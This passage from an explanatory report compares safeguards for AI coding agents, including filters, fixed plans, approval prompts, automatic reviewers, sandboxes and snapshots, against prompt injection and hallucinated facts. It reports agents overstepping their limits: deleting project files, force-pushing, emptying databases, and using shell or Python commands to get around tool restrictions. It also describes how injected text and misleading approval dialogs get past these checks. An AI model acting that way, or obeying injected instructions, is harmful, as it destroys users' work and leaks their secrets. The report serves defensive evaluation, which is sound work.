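Filtering doesn't prevent hallucination, because the model invents the fact after the filter runs. A careless filter could even make hallucination more likely. If it removes a harmless passage that names the right package, the model may guess a name instead. Similarly, Akhond and colleagues warn that removing too much private data from prompts often degrades a model's performance.

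### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In a strict version called CaMeL, the system makes a fixed plan based on the user's request and then carries it out, so a hidden comment in an issue can't add a step.

Joos and Pradel argue that fixed plans suit coding poorly because an agent has to change its plan when a test fails. In the "fix the failing tests" example, nobody can list the files to edit before reading the error messages, and those messages may contain untrusted text.

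Drift is more flexible. One model makes a plan, another checks each tool call against the plan and can revise the plan, and a third removes injected instructions from tool output. In the comparison, Drift stopped about two-thirds of the attacks in the task description and none of the others. The test was difficult for Drift because it makes its plan from the task description, which contained the attacker's instructions. When those instructions told the agent to run a planted script, Drift added that step to its plan.

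Claude Code applies the separation to its automatic reviewer, a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not tool output or the agent's explanations. Instructions in a malicious file can still mislead the agent, but they don't reach the classifier directly.

Hiding tool output from the classifier protects it against injection but makes hallucination harder to detect. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to act on "job abc123" when the user never named that job. The classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. The tool output would show which, but Anthropic accepts this limitation because the output could also contain an attack.

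### Checking that names and targets are real

A check compares a detail in a tool call with the real environment before the call runs. The harness can look up a package in the registry, list a folder to confirm a path, or print a database's address. Such a check usually takes one harmless operation and addresses hallucination directly by supplying the missing fact.

Checking that a package exists isn't always enough. A registry lookup six months after Churilov's test would still have rejected about 99% of the package names that the models invented, but the few that people had registered by then are the ones where a check matters most. The 99% figure also makes lookups seem more effective than they are, because the study counted only names that didn't exist at the time of the test. In *Names Can Hurt*, half of the names that small models hallucinated already existed.

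A list of approved packages is a stronger safeguard than a registry lookup because it can block both invented packages and ones an attacker has planted. Auto mode's narrow exceptions let an agent install packages already declared in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies. Such a list works only if the agent can't add to it. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without review, so the exception would be weak if it also covered packages the agent had just added.

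Checking that a target exists doesn't help when the agent picks a real target that is the wrong one. In the earlier example of resetting a test database, the shared database existed, and the command worked. A useful check would have compared the shared database's address with the one the developer meant, which the developer would have had to record somewhere.

Anthropic has added two checks of this kind to auto mode. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the repository's current git status. Before a push, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Both checks can help whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. They have to run immediately before the action because conditions may have changed since earlier in the session.

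The case for checking names and targets rests mainly on reasoning, because Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these checks and Joos and Pradel didn't test lookups.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop an unsafe action caused by either prompt injection or hallucination, because the developer may notice a strange web address or know that a folder doesn't exist. This safeguard depends on the developer's attention, which declines as they see more prompts.

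Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both safeguards would have stopped 943.

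The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. A developer guarding a live database might do much better, but fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

Approval rates alone are weaker evidence that users approve by reflex, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Anthropic takes its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many click through by reflex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

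Frequent approval prompts also lead developers to remove the protection. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow some shell commands in advance. Most of them had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Even an attentive developer may not learn enough from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts, like the one for `python3 setup.py` described earlier, contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse.

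Some dialogs have also shown the wrong target, as Wiz's *GhostApproval* described in July 2026. A project can contain a link that looks like an ordinary file but points to a file elsewhere on the machine. In some tools, the dialog named the link, but the edit changed the file it pointed to. In others, the agent made the edit before the developer could respond, so the dialog only let them undo it.

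According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Wiz reported the flaw to six vendors, and there is no evidence that attackers have exploited it. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high-severity or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although current versions of Claude Code show where such links lead. That argument is unconvincing if the approval dialog names the wrong file, because approving a change to one file doesn't authorise a change to another.

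### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from prompt injection and overeagerness, but its auto mode blocks the action in all three cases. A fast filter screens the tool calls, and a slower stage reconsiders any that the filter flags.

| Anthropic's test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
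| 52 real overeager actions | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 calls would have about one wrong refusal, which usually requires only one retry. The 17% figure is much less certain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

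Anthropic explains the causes separately but doesn't measure them separately. It says it tuned the classifier for honest mistakes as well as overeagerness, but gives no error rate for honest mistakes. The data-theft test doesn't isolate prompt injection either. We therefore can't tell from these figures how well auto mode stops unsafe actions caused by hallucinations.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push, which can overwrite history on the server. The classifier can make the same mistake as an agent that wrongly assumes it has permission.

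Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because developers may choose manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI's Auto-review reviews only actions that need to leave the Codex sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and the rest stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review.

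In the researchers' synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when cases of deletion and data tampering were included, though the researchers considered most of the extra misses minor. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for that test, and OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

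Most hallucinations that cause damage inside the sandbox never trigger auto-review. If an agent wrongly decides that a project file is unused and deletes it, no review takes place because the command doesn't need to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which people or other models misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't regard auto-review as a security guarantee.

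### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company limits its own agents' network access by allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains. If an agent obeyed a hidden instruction to send a token to an attacker's server, these rules would block the request or require approval for it. They are less useful if the attacker can receive data through an allowed service.

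A sandbox keeps a hallucinating agent from damaging anything outside its boundary, but it protects almost nothing inside. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files that the sandbox allowed them to change. A tighter boundary blocks more legitimate work, and repeated interruptions lead developers to switch the sandbox off. In an extreme case, Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and refused everything outside its preset rules. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks.

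The most popular advice on Reddit is to use restrictive settings, but how well they work depends heavily on which part of the system enforces them. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could get around limits on the harness's built-in tools by using shell commands. In 52 reports, some of which may overlap with the 77, the harness filtered commands by their text. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. AgentSpec's rules avoided part of this problem by refusing every use of Python, but a quarter of the agent's harmless tool calls failed. Running the agent under a separate user account without access to private files is a better way to restrict it, because the operating system enforces the limit for every command.

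Narrow credentials apply the same principle to outside services. A token that works only on a staging system can't delete a production database, even if the agent believes it should or an attacker tells it to. A Reddit commenter recommended this separation: "You should have different env for local dev and production". The developer has to create and maintain separate credentials and keep broader ones out of the agent's reach. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its powerful token in an unrelated file.

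AgentBouncer can be more selective than an ordinary sandbox, but it would probably miss many unsafe actions caused by hallucinations. Deleting an apparently unused source file looks reasonable during a coding task, and if the model has already approved changes to the whole folder, the cache allows the deletion without another review. When an agent empties a database, AgentBouncer may detect only the server's address, not the command.

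### Version control, snapshots and backups

Recovery tools can undo damage without identifying its cause, but only if an intact copy exists. Among the reports with a known outcome, Zhong and colleagues classified 31% as easy to recover from, for example with git, and 29% as recoverable with substantial effort. The rest involved permanent loss.

Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include files containing passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. A backup avoids this problem only if the agent can't access it.

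Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to cover these gaps. It holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS also requires the user's permission before the agent can read sensitive files, since nothing can undo a read.

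The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 routine jobs with hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten jobs and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, including one where it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder.

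YoloFS still held those three sets of changes for the user to reject, so the original files were intact. But the test had no real user to reject them, and the approval study suggests people can miss obvious dangers. Reviewing a list of deleted files once at the end may be easier than judging hundreds of commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

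YoloFS didn't make 112 simple file tasks harder for Claude Code. The agent succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the average number of user interactions per task was 0.4 with it and 0.9 without it.

None of the 11 jobs directly tested hallucination or prompt injection, because the agents could reasonably expect a formatter to format code. The list of changes should still help with hallucination, since it lets the agent compare what it assumed with what happened. In the disputed Gemini CLI case, such a list would have shown whether the `move` command had overwritten any files. The list should help less with injection, because an agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to reverse the attacker's changes. YoloFS covers only files, so it also can't restore a remote database.

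Stopping a program after it acts has similar limits. AgentSentinel monitors programs and stops those that do something harmful, but in 24 of Joos and Pradel's attacks, it intervened only after the full damage had happened.

### Where protection is uneven

A backup can restore a deleted file but can't make a leaked secret private again, so the developer has to revoke the secret. This limitation matters more for prompt injection than for hallucination, since stealing secrets was the most common goal of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. Even a perfect filter for outside text wouldn't stop an agent from acting on a fact that the model invented.

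| Safeguard | Against prompt injection | Against hallucination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or labelling untrusted text | Can stop attacks it recognises | No protection | False alarms, lost information |
| Separating reading from acting | Strong if the plan is fixed, weaker if it can change | Little, and may hide evidence of an invented fact | Less freedom to adapt |
| Checking names and targets | Little from existence checks, more from approved lists | Direct protection, but not against a wrong target that passes the check | Extra operations, keeping lists current |
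| Approval prompts | Possible, but people miss many dangerous commands | Possible if the developer knows the missing fact | Interruptions, fatigue |
| Automatic reviewers | Good results in vendors' tests, with some misses | Can stop suspicious actions, with no measured rate | Computing time, occasional wrong refusals |
| Sandboxes and narrow credentials | Limit theft and damage | Limit damage to what the agent can reach | Setup, blocked work |
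| Version control, snapshots and backups | Restore files, but not leaked secrets | Restore files if an intact copy exists | Storage, regular saving, review |
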